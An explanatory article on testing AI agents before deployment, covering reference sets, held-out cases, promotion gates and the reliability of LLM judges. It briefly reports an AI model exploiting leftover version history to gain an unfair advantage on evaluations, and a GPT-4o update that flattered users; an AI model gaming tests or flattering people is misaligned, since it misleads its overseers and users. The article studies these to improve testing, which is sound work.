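# Testing a candidate AI agent before deployment with held-out reference sets and LLM judges

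## How a candidate agent is tested before it is deployed

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It receives a request, calls a tool such as a search engine, database or command line, reads the result, and continues until it delivers an answer or completes an action. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles the prompt, executes the tool calls, stores memory and enforces limits. An agent configuration is everything that determines the agent's behaviour and that a team can change between versions: the model, prompts, tools, memory, policies and settings.

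Teams often change configurations, such as when a vendor releases a new model, a product manager rewrites a paragraph of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every request), or an engineer lowers the reasoning effort to save money. Each change produces a candidate, which may replace the incumbent, the configuration now in use. Many teams test the candidate offline, before users see it. They run it on a fixed, versioned collection of cases, called the reference set, and score the results, often with a second language model as the judge. A rule called the gate then turns the scores into a decision to promote the candidate, reject it or send it to a person. The gate's serious error is a false promotion, which means promoting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent or, where the gate permits a small loss, one that is worse by more than the permitted amount.

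### Why a small change can break something far away

Anthropic's online academy gives the example of an insurer's coding agent that reads a file of standing instructions. One line forbids logging request and response bodies in the claims service, because they can hold personal data. A developer trims the file to fit on a page and drops that line, which looks redundant because other safeguards already keep fields tagged as personal out of the logs. When someone then asks the agent to add debug logging, it logs the whole response. None of the response's three fields is tagged as personal, so the change passes the insurer's policy script. But one field is free text, and in the test case it holds a customer's name and phone number. Of five checks on that case, only the one written specifically for this behaviour fails.

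The insurer is made up, but Anthropic had a real case in April 2026. While preparing its coding agent, Claude Code, for a new and wordier model, it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company shipped the change after several weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations showed no regression. After users complained about quality, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed that the length limits had made the agent worse at programming, with a 3% drop, and the company removed the line four days after release.

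Changing any line of a prompt can affect any of the model's decisions, because the model conditions each output on the entire text. By contrast, an edit to a conventional program mostly affects the code that calls the edited part.

Replacing an agent's model can change behaviour that its prompt never specified. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3 on the same prompts. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but accuracy fell in 22.9% of cases. It fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt left unstated, almost twice the share for stated requirements. One minor GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce output that a reader could skim. A team that didn't ask for skimmable output probably doesn't test for it either. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed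 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. They heard that a newer model can break a working agent, and that some teams therefore keep the old model running beside the new one.

Changes that look good individually can also work badly together. In April 2025 OpenAI merged several improvements into an update of GPT-4o, and the resulting model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did a small trial with real users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no evaluation in the deployment process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it within days.

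Ordinary software tests catch only part of this. A unit test runs a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the output with a fixed expected result. This works well on the harness if developers write enough tests. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied 10 large open-source agents, focusing on harness code that depends on model output, such as the code that parses a response or dispatches a tool call. Existing tests executed 44% of its lines on average, ranging from 5% in one project to 93% in another. When the researchers planted artificial faults in that code, the tests caught 34% of them. Their test generator also found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, 88 of them previously unknown, so better conventional testing would close some of the gap.

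Ordinary software tests would miss some of these problems. In the insurer's case, no program code changed, and every existing unit test would still have passed. The model's behavior changed in one situation, and the only way to detect that is to run the agent in that situation and see what the model does. Long sessions are also hard to test. The same Claude Code report describes a caching bug that discarded the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for an hour. The bug got past code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by staff, and the company needed more than a week to find it.

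### From frozen candidate to recorded verdict

Testing starts by freezing the candidate's configuration. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists what the release record has to specify: the model, the prompt, the tools, the code that coordinates them, the sandbox image, the retry rules, and the versions of both the case collection and the checking code. A result labelled only with a model's name leaves out most of what teams change. Any later edit, however small, creates a new, untested candidate. If a candidate fails two cases out of 200 and a developer fixes the prompt, the 198 earlier passes belong to the old configuration, and the whole set has to run again.

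Next, the team runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same cases. Jarmak advises against saving money by copying the incumbent's score from the last report, because dependencies and external services change, and an old score would mix the effects of those changes into the comparison. If the incumbent now fails cases it used to pass, the team should not promote the candidate until someone knows why.

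Each run needs a clean environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left over from earlier trials. Leftover files can also make many runs fail together for a single reason unrelated to the agent. In the insurer example, the script checks out a fresh copy of the old code for each case and deletes the test folder from it, so that the agent cannot read the tests used to grade it.

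There is less agreement on how closely the test environment should resemble production. Google's *From vibe checks to data-driven Agent Evaluation*, a tutorial, deploys the candidate to the live cloud platform as a hidden revision that receives no user traffic, so the test also covers real permissions, timeouts and network delays. Jarmak would cut off the network unless the task needs it, because identical candidates can receive different verdicts if an outside service changes. Where the agent depends on such a service, Jarmak suggests a controlled substitute or a record of the responses. Cutting off the network suits an agent that mostly edits files, but if the agent coordinates several live services, the test would miss many of the ways it can fail.

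Model outputs vary, so a case that passes once may fail the next time. Teams often run each case several times, and must state which measure of success they use. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each independent trial has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@k is reasonable for a tool that drafts several patches for a programmer to pick from, but an agent that issues refunds unattended needs pass^k. Jarmak would set k by the harm of one failed run in production, the variation seen in pilot runs and the budget. Jarmak also warns that a larger k gives a noisy checker more chances to block a sound release.

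The next step is scoring. A deterministic check uses code to test the result, for example by comparing a database's final state with the required one. An LLM judge receives the agent's output or a record of its actions, with instructions on what counts as good, and returns a verdict. People can also grade, but they are slower and more expensive. Anthropic's guide recommends deterministic checks where possible, judges where necessary, and people mainly to validate the rest. It also recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. An agent's own report, such as "Your flight has been booked", is weak evidence until someone finds the reservation in the database.

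Deterministic checks can also give wrong results. A test runner can report success after finding no tests to run, and a report generator can write an empty file, so Jarmak has the gate confirm that the expected number of tests ran and that the required files have content. A failure of the testing equipment, such as a sandbox that never started, needs a separate label, because marking the candidate wrong would unfairly lower its score and marking it as passing could lead to the release of an agent that was never properly tested.

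The team computes the share of cases passed, overall and for each kind of case. It should also make a paired comparison to identify which cases the candidate newly passes and which it newly fails, because the overall share can stay flat while one critical workflow breaks completely.

The team must set the promotion rule before it sees any results. Jarmak's reason is that a team that has seen the results can excuse a regression in a release it favours but hold the same regression against another. If the rule proves too strict, the team changes it in a new version for future candidates. The team stores the verdict with the run records, the rule, and exact snapshots of the cases and settings, so that someone can reconstruct the decision a year later.

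### Making a reference set

The best test cases come from work the agent actually does. Anthropic's guide suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, beginning with what developers already check by hand and then going through the bug tracker and support queue. Jarmak suggests starting with as few as five to ten, taken from merged code changes. Small sets make sense early on, when each change to an agent has a large and obvious effect. Later changes have smaller effects, and the guide says a mature agent may need a larger and harder set to detect them.

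For a coding agent, each of Jarmak's test cases includes the original request, the starting state of the repository, the permitted tools and number of turns, the sandbox settings and the checking code. The change that a human programmer eventually merged can help testers work out the right behaviour, but the fact that it was merged does not prove it was correct. The agent must never be able to read that change.

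Past work is also a selective record. Abandoned tasks leave no merged change to collect, and a rule that admits only changes with tests favours the better-maintained parts of a codebase. Real requests also contain customer data and credentials, and removing them may remove whatever made the task hard. In regulated fields, collecting and labelling the data can take months, as it did for two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed.

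The range of cases in a reference set matters more than their number. Jarmak wants each case to represent a failure that would be damaging if it recurred, a frequent workflow, or an interaction whose state can't be inferred from the final answer. Ten nearly identical formatting fixes add little. The set should also test whether the agent refrains from unnecessary actions. When Anthropic built cases for web search in its chat product, it included both questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A set with only the first kind would reward an agent that searches for everything.

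Most reference sets divide their cases into strata, such as "billing questions" or "critical actions", each with its own pass rate. Teams often include a larger share of critical cases than real traffic contains so that they can observe rare, serious failures. The overall pass rate then doesn't reflect how often the agent would succeed for users. If critical cases make up 20% of the set but only 2% of traffic, the team has to weight each stratum's pass rate by its share of traffic before reporting an overall success rate.

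Each case also needs a standard of success, in one of three forms:

- **A reference answer** is a known good output. It suits questions with one correct reply, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter, and it goes stale when the facts change.
- **A rubric** is a written list of criteria. It suits open-ended work such as a research summary or the tone of a reply, and usually needs a judge or a person to apply it.
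- **An end state** is a condition of the environment after the run, such as a refund recorded in the database. Code can check it, but a correct end state leaves open how the agent got there.

Many test cases combine code checks with an LLM judge. In a customer support example from Anthropic's guide, code checks that the ticket is resolved, the refund was processed, and the agent verified the customer's identity and took no more than ten turns. The judge checks that the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. According to the guide, a case is well made if two domain experts, working separately, would reach the same pass or fail verdict.

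### Wrong labels

Even careful teams make mistakes in designing and grading tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so their results couldn't be reproduced exactly. The score rose to 95% after the bugs were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness. In another case, Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did.

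Wrong labels do not necessarily cancel out when the candidate and incumbent face the same cases. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, found tasks in its own benchmark that told models to reach a stated score but required a higher one to pass. Models that followed the instruction failed, while those that ignored it did better. A pre-deployment test containing such a case would penalise a candidate for following the instruction.

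The standard way to prove that a test case is solvable is to provide a reference solution, a known output that passes every check. Someone then has to read the records of failed runs. In its guide, Anthropic treats a case that no version ever passes as most likely broken, and the company does not accept a score until someone has looked at the cases and some of the runs behind it.

### Development cases and held-out cases

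When a developer reads a failed case and edits the prompt until it passes, the next score on that case partly reflects how well the prompt fits the case, not just how good the agent is. Teams therefore split the reference set in two. The development set contains cases that people may read and use to improve the candidate. The held-out set contains cases that neither human developers nor automatic prompt optimisers use for that purpose.

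In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) tested three models of differing strength, each with a weak and a carefully built set of instructions and safeguards, in healthcare and in finance, for a total of 12 configurations. Bousetouane scored each configuration's readiness out of 100 on a development pack of 25 conversational turns with adversarial traps. A separate exam pack of 10 turns with different traps then determined whether each configuration passed or failed. Every configuration that failed the exam had a lower readiness score than every configuration that passed, except for one pair that tied.

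A gate needs a cut-off rather than an ordering, though, and the same data are less reassuring there. Six configurations scored well enough to count as "ready" or "ready with caveats", but two of them failed the exam. Both ran the weakest model inside the carefully built setting, and high marks for context, compliance and governance had lifted their totals above the cut-off. With 12 configurations and ten exam turns each, the proportion means little, but nobody would have seen those failures without the second pack. The exam was also mild in one sense, because the same software generated both packs, so it tested new traps of a familiar kind but not the unfamiliar kinds that real users bring.

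The insurer's suite adds a case for every production incident, written by the team that owned the incident. That team has just studied and repaired the failure, so the case belongs in the development set. If the held-out set is to cover that kind of failure too, someone else should write a new variant of it. Even if the held-out set is kept secret, it becomes less useful over time, because each verdict reveals a little about its contents.

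### When a case has done its job

Once an agent passes a test case every time, that case no longer helps in choosing between two good versions. Anthropic's guide addresses this with two suites. A capability suite holds tasks that the agent still struggles with, so its pass rate starts low. A regression suite holds tasks that the agent should always manage, and its pass rate should stay near 100%. When the agent masters a capability task, the task "graduates" to the regression suite, where it is used to detect any later loss of the skill.

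A case that every version has passed may still be useful, because ten versions may pass it and the eleventh may drop the line about logging. Jarmak would retire a case only when the work it represents no longer exists or its checks no longer match what the team wants. Teams should avoid replacing cases silently, since swapping hard old cases for easy new ones makes the agent appear to improve. When the set changes, Jarmak gives it a new version number, reports results for a while on the cases shared by the old and new sets, and sets a new baseline.

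### What the rule does with the numbers

Suppose a team has a reference set of 200 held-out cases. The judge passes the incumbent on 170 of them, or 85%, and the candidate on 164, or 82%. Case by case, the results look like this:

| | Incumbent passes | Incumbent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate passes | 152 | 12 | 164 |
| Candidate fails | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The candidate gained 12 cases and lost 18. The two versions had the same result on the other 170, so the difference between them comes from only 30 cases. The team's rule, written beforehand, allows a drop of up to 3 points. The drop is exactly 3 points, so the gate promotes the candidate.

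A different rule would have treated the same numbers differently. The simplest kind is a fixed threshold. Google's tutorial fails the build if the mean of any metric falls below 0.75, and by that standard both versions pass easily. A fixed threshold is easy to explain and needs no second run of the incumbent. It also stays silent while an agent slides from 85% to 76%. The insurer's suite uses the strictest threshold, every case passing, which suits a small regression suite and would block nearly everything on a harder set. (Anthropic notes that a suite of 20 to 50 cases may set a lower bar.)

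Comparing a candidate with the incumbent catches a decline in performance, but the result depends on how large a drop is tolerated. With no tolerance, many candidates that are just as good as the incumbent would fail because of random variation. With a tolerance of 3 points per release, five promotions in a row could take the agent from 85% to 70% without breaking the rule, because each promoted candidate becomes the next incumbent. A sensible gate therefore sets both a permitted drop and a minimum score. For one of their own projects, Jarmak combines a statistical comparison with an absolute limit on the change, and the result can be a pass, a warning or a failure.

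Beyond promote and reject, a third outcome gives doubtful cases somewhere to go, and a fourth deals with evidence that never arrived. The fullest worked-out version comes from Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*. AGO is a gate that an Italian consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. Its rule first gives each case one of four states:

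- **Not evaluable**, if no metric produced a result.
- **Block**, if the case failed a metric that the team has marked as blocking, or one on a fixed critical list that includes leaked personal data, forbidden phrases, wrong sources and invalid output formats.
- **Manual review**, if it failed any other metric, apart from those the team merely observes.
- **Promote**, if none of these applies.

The results of the individual cases then determine the result of the whole run. If any case is blocked, the candidate is blocked. If no case can be evaluated, the run is not evaluable. Otherwise, if any case needs review or AGO could not evaluate it, a person reviews the candidate. The candidate qualifies for promotion only if none of these conditions applies.

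Missing evidence can therefore never count as a pass. In the running example, if the candidate had crashed the test equipment on ten of the 36 cases it failed, and the software had silently left those ten out of the average, the candidate would have scored 164 out of 190, or 86%, and would seem to beat the incumbent. AGO applies the same caution to the judge. If the judge returns a malformed score, the software records a failed metric and sends the case to a person. It does not substitute a zero, because that would look the same as a genuine score of zero.

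Bousetouane's gate places an agent in one of four bands: blocked, not ready, ready with caveats or ready. It treats missing evidence similarly, capping the final score below the release threshold if a required dimension lacks evidence, however high the average is. The cap also applies if the agent commits a critical safety failure.

AGO also estimates the probability that the candidate's true pass rate is more than 3 points below the incumbent's. By default, it blocks the candidate if that probability is 0.8 or more and flags it for review at 0.5 or more. A stricter profile flags it for review from 0.4. For the running example, treated as a single stratum, the formula gives just under 0.5, so this check would promote the candidate under the default profile and send it to a person for review under the strict one.

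Zeloni and colleagues tested the effect of adding human review as a third outcome by simulating candidates that were truly 5 points worse than the incumbent. With 200 cases, a simple two-outcome rule like the one in the running example promoted 29.3% of them. The strict profile promoted 22.2%, sent 41.6% to a person and blocked the rest. It also held back 23.8% of candidates that were no different from the incumbent, so the protection takes people's time. The default profile did no better than the simple rule in some of the simulated conditions, because a review state helps only if the threshold sends enough doubtful candidates there.

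AGO's full rule is even stricter. If the team lets the judge's failures trigger review, a single failed case sends a version to a person, and both versions in the running example would be sent. This suits a consultancy whose staff must defend each decision to a client, but a team that changes its prompt every day would soon stop reading the reviews.

### How common such gates are

The surveys record which evaluation methods teams use, not how many teams have a complete pre-deployment test. Pan and colleagues gathered their data between April and November 2025. Of 31 respondents with deployed agents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human review, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used rule-based checks; respondents could give several answers. Among the 20 teams they interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set and relied on trials with live users, user feedback and monitoring. All the interviewed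 teams that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. The samples are small and drawn disproportionately from the researchers' own networks, but they suggest that in 2025 teams lacked a reference set more often than they lacked a judge.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent repositories with at least 100 stars on GitHub. Of these, 87.3% had conventional tests, and 49.7% had some form of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial testing. Only eight had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. These figures are based on the files in each repository, which don't show whether a benchmark is run before each release, so the share of projects that require an agent to pass an evaluation before release is probably well below half.

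People disagree about how much teams that do have one should trust a decision like the promotion above. Some would base the decision on the judge's verdicts if they agree closely enough with human labels on a sample of runs. Others say that 85% and 82% are only rates of judge approval, and that a team must correct them for the judge's measured errors before comparing them. Some engineers would base the decision on deterministic checks and treat the judge's verdicts as advisory. The most sceptical view is that an offline gate can screen out bad candidates, but choosing between good ones requires evidence from real use.

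## How an LLM judge scores an agent's run

Older automatic metrics mostly counted the words that a text shared with a reference, which is a poor guide to the quality of an open-ended reply. Two papers from 2023 made it common for one language model to grade another instead. *G-Eval*, by Liu and colleagues, used GPT-4 to score generated text such as summaries. Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and had a judge model rate chatbots' replies. They reported that GPT-4's preferences agreed with people's more than 80% of the time. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) traces the case for LLM judges to that result.

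Those first judges graded text. An agent's run also contains actions, so the team has to decide how much of the run to show the judge, as well as what to ask about it.

### One run, from record to verdict

This case adapts the support example in Anthropic's guide, with invented details. A customer whose new kettle arrived cracked is writing for the third time to ask for a $64 refund. The agent verifies the customer's identity, retrieves the refund policy, refunds the $64, sends a confirmation and closes the ticket. Its last message apologises and promises that the money will arrive within 3 business days, although the policy it retrieved specifies 5 to 10.

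The judge's prompt contains everything the judge will know about this run:

- the task, meaning the customer's messages and the agent's instructions
- the standard, meaning a rubric and, if there is one, a reference answer (here, "a full refund of $64")
- the agent's final message
- the record of tool calls, including the policy text that came back
- the end state, with the ticket closed and a $64 refund in the database

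Then come the instructions, which might read:

> Judge the run on each criterion separately. First quote the passage that supports your answer, then answer Yes, No or Unknown. Answer Unknown if you do not have the information you need.
>
> 1. The agent acknowledges that the customer has had to write repeatedly.
> 2. The agent explains what it has done and what happens next.
> 3. Every statement about policy agrees with the policy text that the agent retrieved.

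Asking for the evidence before the answer can improve the verdict. The "Unknown" option follows Anthropic's advice to give the judge a way out, since otherwise it may make something up. The judge replies in a fixed format, usually JSON, which has named fields that a program can read. As a table, a good verdict on this run would be:

| Criterion | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledges repeated contact | "I'm sorry you've had to write three times" | Yes |
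| 2. Explains action and next step | States the $64 refund and when it will arrive | Yes |
| 3. Agrees with retrieved policy | Message promises 3 business days; policy gives 5 to 10 | No |

Ordinary code converts these answers into a result for the run. Suppose the run also passes the four code checks from the support example in the previous section. Anthropic describes three ways to combine such results. If every check and criterion must pass, this run fails. If they all carry equal weight and the pass mark is 80%, it passes with six out of seven, even though the customer received a false promise. A hybrid rule could require the third criterion and count the rest towards a total. The team also needs a rule for Unknown answers, and the safest is to send the run to a person.

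### With and without a reference answer

When the right answer is short, the judge's job can be much simpler. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) includes the full prompt used to grade answers to elementary puzzles. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives the question, a model's response and the correct answer, and replies only Yes or No. Much of the prompt sets rules for what counts as the same answer: "ten" matches 10, and 180 minutes matches 3 hours. A second model, Claude Fable 5.2, later audited the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible. It didn't audit the answers the judge accepted, so the audit can't show how many of those were wrong.

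In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models a similar job, marking 600 answers to very hard exam questions with the correct answer in view. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, the judges' accuracy averaged 96.5%, and the worst combination scored 92.7%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because for 553 of the 600 answers the researchers treated the judges' own near-unanimous vote as the correct mark.

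Without a reference, the choice of judge matters far more. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on JudgeBench, where the judge picks the objectively better of two answers in areas such as mathematics and coding. Accuracy ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and guessing would give about 50%. The two studies used different problems and mostly different judges, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much a reference helps. A plausible explanation for the gap is that almost any current model can compare an answer with a key, while a judge without a key has to be able to solve the problem.

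A judge can also write its own answer key, which helps only if the key is right. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult requests. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), its standard prompt tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing two replies.

A useful reference for an agent is often a short list of facts that the reply must get right. If the reference answer in the kettle case had included "5 to 10 business days", a judge could have caught the false promise from the final message alone.

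### How much of the run the judge sees

As the case stands, a judge that sees only the final message cannot catch that promise. The message is polite and clear, and 3 business days sounds reasonable. The best answer the judge could give on the third criterion is Unknown.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) found similar blind spots in a release gate for a multi-agent marketing assistant. On a sample of 60 cases, an LLM judge reading the response text agreed with the gate's verdict only slightly more often than expected by chance. Many of the disagreements came from overly slow responses or requests sent to the wrong agent, neither of which is visible in the text. The judge also caught poor content that the gate's structural checks had missed. Giving the judge the full record might have exposed the routing errors, but code can check routes and response times with less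 computation.

The full record also has drawbacks, since it can be very long and can lead the judge to grade the agent's steps as well as the result. A rubric should therefore mention the steps only where they matter, such as when the agent must verify a customer's identity before refunding money.

Some judges can use tools to search the record instead of reading all of it. Others take part in the test. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a life-simulation game in which AI agents play members of a family. Designers wrote 32 criteria, such as how a character handles conflict. One judge read a log of a finished session, and another could search the log and reread events. The third joined the game as a family member and created the situations it needed. For example, it asked another character to fetch a coffee and watched whether the coffee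 came. All three judges used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and could answer pass, fail or insufficient evidence.

| Judge | Reached a pass or fail verdict | Agreed with human label | Found human-labelled passes | Found human-labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the log | 56% | 33% | 64% | 8% |
| Searches the log | 54% | 40% | 51% | 32% |
| Takes part | 92% | 70% | 82% | 60% |

Letting the judge search helped it find failures but made it miss some passes. Letting it take part in the session helped much more, mainly because nobody in an ordinary session happened to break a promise or insult anyone, so the log held no evidence on those criteria. Part of the gap arose because an answer of "insufficient" counted as a disagreement with the human label.

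A gate with a good reference set has less need of such a judge, because its cases already include the difficult situations. A judge that improvises also weakens the comparison between candidate and incumbent, since the two may face different tests. It seems better suited to finding new cases, which the team can then write down and give to both versions.

### What to ask the judge for

The judge in the kettle case scored one run by itself. It could instead have compared the candidate's run with the incumbent's on the same case and chosen the better one. A comparison can pick up differences between two runs that would both pass, such as a clearer explanation. But the better run may still be unacceptable, and the result can't be checked against a fixed minimum. Comparison also roughly doubles the text the judge has to read and makes the verdict depend on which run comes first.

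When a judge scores single outputs, the team has to choose between yes-or-no criteria and a rating scale. A scale can record degrees of quality, but judges may not use all of it. In Ayyagari's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave MT-Bench answers an average of 9.58 out of 10, which leaves little room to show that a new version has improved. Absolute scores also differed by about 2 points between judges, so a pass mark of 8 could be strict with one judge and lax with another.

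A judge's scores also depend on the numbers on the rating scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the toxicity of sentences on four scales, converted the results to a range of 1 to 7, and compared them with people's ratings. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. The worst scale, −3 to 3, made judges overrate toxicity, probably because they treated its zero as "neutral" and not as the midpoint. Across toxicity and sentiment, the finer scales (0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) produced scores slightly closer to human ratings than the coarser ones did.

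These results don't show that yes-or-no questions are more accurate than ratings, because the researchers used the two for different tasks. The stronger argument for yes-or-no questions is that a team can check whether "the agent quoted the correct refund period" is true, whereas two careful people may never agree on whether a reply deserves a 7 or an 8.

The last choice is whether the judge gives one overall verdict or a separate verdict on each criterion. Anthropic recommends separate verdicts and suggests a separate judge call for each criterion, though its guide gives no measurements to support this. Separate calls cost more, but they show what went wrong and make a single weak criterion easier to find.

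In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) wrote short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was known in advance, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them. The judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Just 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team with these results would know which lines to rewrite first.

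The pass mark affects how often the judge's errors on individual items change the final result. Zhu's judge was right on about 95% of individual items, but when an answer needed six of the ten items to pass, its pass or fail decision was right 90% of the time. Many answers had totals close to six, so one wrongly accepted item was often enough to turn a fail into a pass. With a pass mark of four items, the decision was right 96% of the time.

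### Different verdicts on the same run

Language models normally choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should in theory produce the same verdict every time. In practice, verdicts can still vary. Ayyagari suspects that one cause is tiny rounding differences, which arise because commercial services process many requests together and spread them over different machines. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these differences can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then changes too.

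Lowering a judge's temperature makes its verdicts change less often. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small, older judges on 29 questions. Going from temperature 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on identical inputs. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison ranged from 0.13%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark, to 9.7%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was about 5%. With that judge, these differences largely averaged out over hundreds of questions, and no tested model went from beating the baseline to losing to it.

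Yorke found more variation. GPT-4.1 compared the same two models' answers to 500 requests at temperature 0, with each pair shown in both orders. On an unchanged rerun, the result (win, loss or tie) changed for 21.2% of requests, but the overall score moved by only about a point out of 100 because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 results moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and the winner and loser swapped places on only 2.0% of all requests. Close calls are common when two models are almost equally good, as these were. A candidate is often very similar to the incumbent, so teams that compare their outputs should expect many close calls too.

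Newer judges are more consistent but still don't always repeat their verdicts. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), judges from 2026 repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts when comparing answers. Judging one criterion at a time doesn't remove the problem. In a small check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an LLM judge named Luna graded 82 items twice, on criteria with several levels, and gave the same verdict both times on 71.

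In the running example from the previous section, the judge gave 400 verdicts, one for each version on 200 cases. If it changed about 20 of them (5%) on a rerun, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt the candidate, the gap between the versions would typically shift by four or five cases, or about 2 points. The candidate's drop was exactly at the permitted limit of 3 points, so nearly half of such reruns would reject it. A gate that blocks a release over one failed critical case is even more sensitive to changed verdicts, because changes in other cases can't offset a change in that one.

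The team can measure this variation by having the judge score the same stored runs several times. Rerunning the agent would mix the judge's inconsistency with the agent's own. Ayyagari recommends at least five repeats. For critical cases, the team could then take a majority vote over the repeats, although this cannot correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

### Which output comes first

A judge that compares two outputs may favour one because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were also among the judges that most reliably repeated their verdicts, so rerunning them in the same order would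 have made them look trustworthy despite their bias.

This measure can miss inconsistency on individual pairs, because a judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others may score near zero. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) therefore counts how often a judge picks the same position, and so a different summary, after the two summaries trade places. When the judges had to choose a winner, this happened for 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120b and 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1.

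By contrast, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found no position bias in any of the 2026 LLM judges it tested. Newer models may well have improved, but the type of material matters too. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 4.1 points on MT-Bench's chat answers. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model strongly preferred the second position. In 794 of the 908 comparisons where the order affected its verdict, it chose the second summary both times. So even if a judge shows little bias on someone else's benchmark, the team still needs to test it on their own cases.

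The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same output wins both times. Treating the rest as ties discards little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench and found that verdicts that changed with the order matched the correct answer only 47% to 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Verdicts that stayed the same were right 60% to 69% of the time, so agreement between the two orders is still weak evidence on hard problems.

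If the judge is allowed to answer "equal", its verdict is consistent when it gives that answer in both orders of presentation, but not when it picks a winner in one of them. If the software records both cases as ties, the team can't tell whether the versions performed alike or the judge was inconsistent.

### The wording of the rubric

Changing a judge's instructions can change which runs pass, even if the judge's accuracy stays the same. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a minimal prompt with a long one that included detailed rules, examples and a step-by-step procedure. Accuracy hardly differed, but passing a wrong answer accounted for 81% of the judges' errors with the minimal prompt and 52% with the long one. A gate using the long prompt would therefore pass fewer bad runs but block more good ones. Lowering the judges' reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to accuracy or leniency,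 so a team could use a lower setting to save money.

Wording can also change individual verdicts while barely moving the overall score. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of results differed from those under the standard prompt, about 7 points more than reruns alone would explain, but the overall score moved by only half a point. Another prompt asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. With that prompt, far fewer results changed on a rerun (5.6%), but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% and the score moved by 4 points. The experiment shows that a judge can become more consistent by calling more ties, but it can't show which prompt was better, because Yorke had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with.

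Zhu recommends having the judge score the same answers under several phrasings of the same instruction to find out how much a rubric's wording matters. Repeating a single phrasing only measures random variation. If two reasonable phrasings of "explains what happens next" lead to different verdicts on the same run, the criterion probably needs to be more specific.

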